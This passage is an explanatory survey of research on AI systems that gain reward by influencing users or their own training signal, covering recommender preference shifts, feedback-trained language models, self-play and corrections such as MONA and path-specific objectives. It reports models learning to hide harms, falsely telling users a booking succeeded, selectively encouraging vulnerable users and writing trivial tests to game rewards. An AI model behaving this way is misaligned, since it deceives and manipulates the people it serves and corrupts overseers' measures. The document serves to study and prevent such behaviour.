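Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topic they saw and used the service more if they liked the recommendations. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that testing a weak learner may miss a problem that a stronger one would show.

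### Changes in users' preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what a recommender gains by changing what people like. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more consistently, which makes them easier to please. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

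The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximises only immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then trained both again with an objective that also valued each item by the user's original preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated users.

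| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. The new objective reduced engagement by 30% and raised both other values. The sum rose partly because the new objective maximises it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to make reinforcement learning act on the incentive, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders do this.

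A company doesn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also learned a model of the users from recorded choices and trained recommenders on it. When they evaluated these recommenders with the true preferences, the new objective scored 15.52 and ordinary training 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the score for ordinary training at 7.17, more than twice the true value, so a company relying on such a model could underestimate the harm.

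### Language models trained on user feedback

The experiment closest to the flattery example is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In one set of two-turn conversations, users asked whether they should do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who did it had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to raise ratings so consistently.

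Other harmful behaviour in the study didn't depend on changing the user. In simulated therapy sessions, the model gave only one reply, and users who already wanted to drink or gamble rated the reply highly if it encouraged them. Subtracting the user's mood from the rating would not correct this, because the bad reply itself earns the high rating.

When only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to give it to those users while treating the rest appropriately. In another test, the two kinds of users gave identical information at the start, so the model could tell them apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the users who rewarded harmful behaviour and 20% of the others. An assistant that flatters only the customers whose mood it can improve would be similarly hard to detect from its average behaviour.

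Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps, but this didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour than one or two steps. They attribute this result to unstable training. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether longer horizons make language models more manipulative.

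*PRISM-X* (2026) measured how users and assistants affect each other in longer conversations. With real people, sycophancy (telling others what they want to hear) escalated on both sides, as more from either side was followed by more from the other. Simulated users were much more sycophantic from their first response, and as their sycophancy increased, the model's decreased. A company that trains its assistant on simulated customers could therefore teach it the wrong response to a change in a customer's mood.

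*FIGS* (2026) tested three assistants with several user simulators and found sycophancy failure rates of 38–42% for DeepSeek, 57–64% for GLM and 67–72% for Gemini. The choice of simulator made little difference, but the rates could still be different with real users if all the simulators differ from people in the same way. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether assistants encourage emotional attachment, cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which continued sycophancy can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. These results show how a conversation can change a user, but not that training rewarded the assistants for changing users.

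### Models that choose their own tasks

Prompt difficulty also stops being an uncontrolled component when a model writes its own prompts. In self-play, a proposer creates tasks and a solver attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common form of the rewards. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the solver solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, unless s is 0 or 1. The two roles need different rewards because a proposer that also earned 1 for each correct answer would gain by writing trivial tasks.

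A proposer rewarded for difficulty has an incentive to create luck. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the proposer earns nothing when all eight have the same result. The proposer's average reward is then

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. If the proposer asks the solver to guess which of four numbers a hidden test will accept, p is 0.25 and the reward is almost the same. The solver can never improve at this task, so the proposer can keep earning that reward forever. The solver's updates would depend only on luck within each group of attempts.

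*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) identifies this kind of dominant strategy, in which the proposer fixes the solver's success rate whatever the solver does. It adds that a proposer may never find such a strategy if it doesn't know how its training works, and recommends stopping self-play before the proposer can fully exploit the rules.

Other systems check each task before using it. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a filter controls which tasks enter the training data. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards tasks that are malformed or impossible to verify and gives the proposer no reward for them. But a guessing task can be well formed and have a definite answer, so such a check might not reject it.

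### Shorter horizons

One way to reduce the incentive to change later inputs is to train each action only on its immediate reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this helps in some cases but not others. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob dislikes them, but they turn him into a believer, and it then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. The system therefore loses points over one step, breaks even over two, and gains over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such problems, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

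A short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, so only a system that optimizes for later rewards has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method from the previous section, adds an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic check rewarded valid and correct test cases but did not measure how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write test cases that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its training reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA,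 the model earned a lower training reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, multi-step exploits could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes.

MONA doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward in a single step. If the customer gives a rating immediately after each reply, flattery can improve the customer's mood and the rating within one turn, so a shorter horizon makes no difference.

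### Reward based on the original input

The company can calculate the reward from the mood in which each customer arrived, instead of limiting how far ahead the agent looks. Both strategies in the flattery example then get an average mood of 5, so solving directly earns 5.9 and flattery earns 5.4. The predicted-clicks design from the previous section does something similar for a user's opinions.

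Separating a policy's effects from its inputs is harder when the original state isn't clearly defined. A customer's mood at the start of their tenth conversation may depend on the previous nine. If a reply on Monday worsens the customer's mood on Thursday, a reward measured from their mood on arrival that Thursday treats the damage as part of the original input. Measuring from their mood at the start of the first conversation avoids this, but the customer may have changed since then for unrelated reasons.

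Carroll and colleagues identify two further problems with using a person's original preferences. The first is lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the best policy keeps showing them to him, and if he later changes his mind, it steers him back toward them. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because by then he may want to see conspiracy theories again. The second is that satisfying the original preferences can itself require an unwanted change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

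### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more general version of this correction. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, as a person's political opinions may be. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

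Z is the delicate variable, and Z_ā is the value it would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā. The agent still gets credit for other effects of its action but gains nothing from changing Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

If the default action in the flattery example is to solve the problem directly, the average mood in the calculation is 5 for both strategies, so the result is the same as with a reward based on arrival mood. Because mood only adds to the rating, subtracting the final mood would lead to the same choice.

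A path-specific objective also works when there is no separate amount to subtract. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10 but is blocked by a person standing next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path because it treats their new position as given.

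The designer has to decide what would have happened to Z by default. They can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or, most simply, keep Z at its current value. All three made users' preferences change more slowly in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping eventually made preferences change more, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

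Preferences still changed with all three options. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in everything they saw. A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

The objective is also hard to estimate outside a simulator. It combines the effects of one action with the mood that would have followed another, and a real customer can't experience both. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that, beyond a single step, even experiments can't generally determine this quantity without further assumptions.

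### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

Some agents learn what their reward should be while trying to maximise it. Suppose the support company asks each customer at the end of a conversation whether they wanted a solution or just a friendly chat, and scores the assistant on whether it provided that. If a friendly chat is easier to provide, the assistant can raise its score by persuading customers that they wanted one.

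*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if medicine is the right career. The child adopts the answer of whichever parent they ask first.

- If the mother always recommends banking and the father always recommends medicine, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask.
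- If each parent independently recommends either career with equal probability, the process is unriggable. On average, the child's choice of parent doesn't favour either career, but it can still change the answer in a particular case.
- If both parents always give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable. The answer depends only on facts about the world, and the child can do no more than discover it.

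An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one the agent is rewarded for, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Keeping the average reward function the same under every policy is therefore not enough, because the agent may still change which reward function applies in which situation.

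Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In a small grid world version of the career problem, the default policy was to ask the mother, and every move reduced the reward by 0.1. The table compares the best policies under the ordinary and counterfactual methods. The second column gives the ordinary policy's score under its own learned reward, and the third gives its score under the mother's answer.

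| Parents' answers | Ordinary, by its own reward | Ordinary, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent takes four extra moves to walk to the mother and hear an answer that is already certain. In the second, it never asks, because asking would commit it to the doctor's reward. It stays undecided and takes the banker's prize, which it values at half of 10. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

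The counterfactual method requires designers to decide in advance what counts as a valid answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. A company may want to make such changes to correct scoring mistakes.

### When influence is wanted

All these corrections can also remove useful influence. A tutor should change what a student understands, and a therapist may need to change how a client feels. Subtracting Thursday's mood, for example, removes the assistant's incentive to be patient on Monday. The same calculation removes its incentive to flatter, so the company has to decide which changes in mood it wants.

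Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, including ones that score each moment by the person's current, original or final preferences. Each objective either allowed unwanted influence in some cases or was too cautious. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if it ranks at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test.

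Corrections can also lower measured performance, as with the recommender that lost 30% of its engagement. In the flattery example, the company gives up 0.3 points of average rating to solve more than twice as many problems, which is worthwhile if it wants solutions. The loss is more serious when a correction rules out a good strategy that no overseer would have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training today's models with MONA, both for this reason and because the risks from current systems are limited.

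A path-specific objective can, in principle, block some routes to the reward and leave others open. Suppose that solving a problem also makes customers more cheerful. The company could keep the solution's effect on mood in the reward and remove only the effect of flattery. But it would need to know how much each contributed to a customer's mood, and it can't determine this from the final rating alone.
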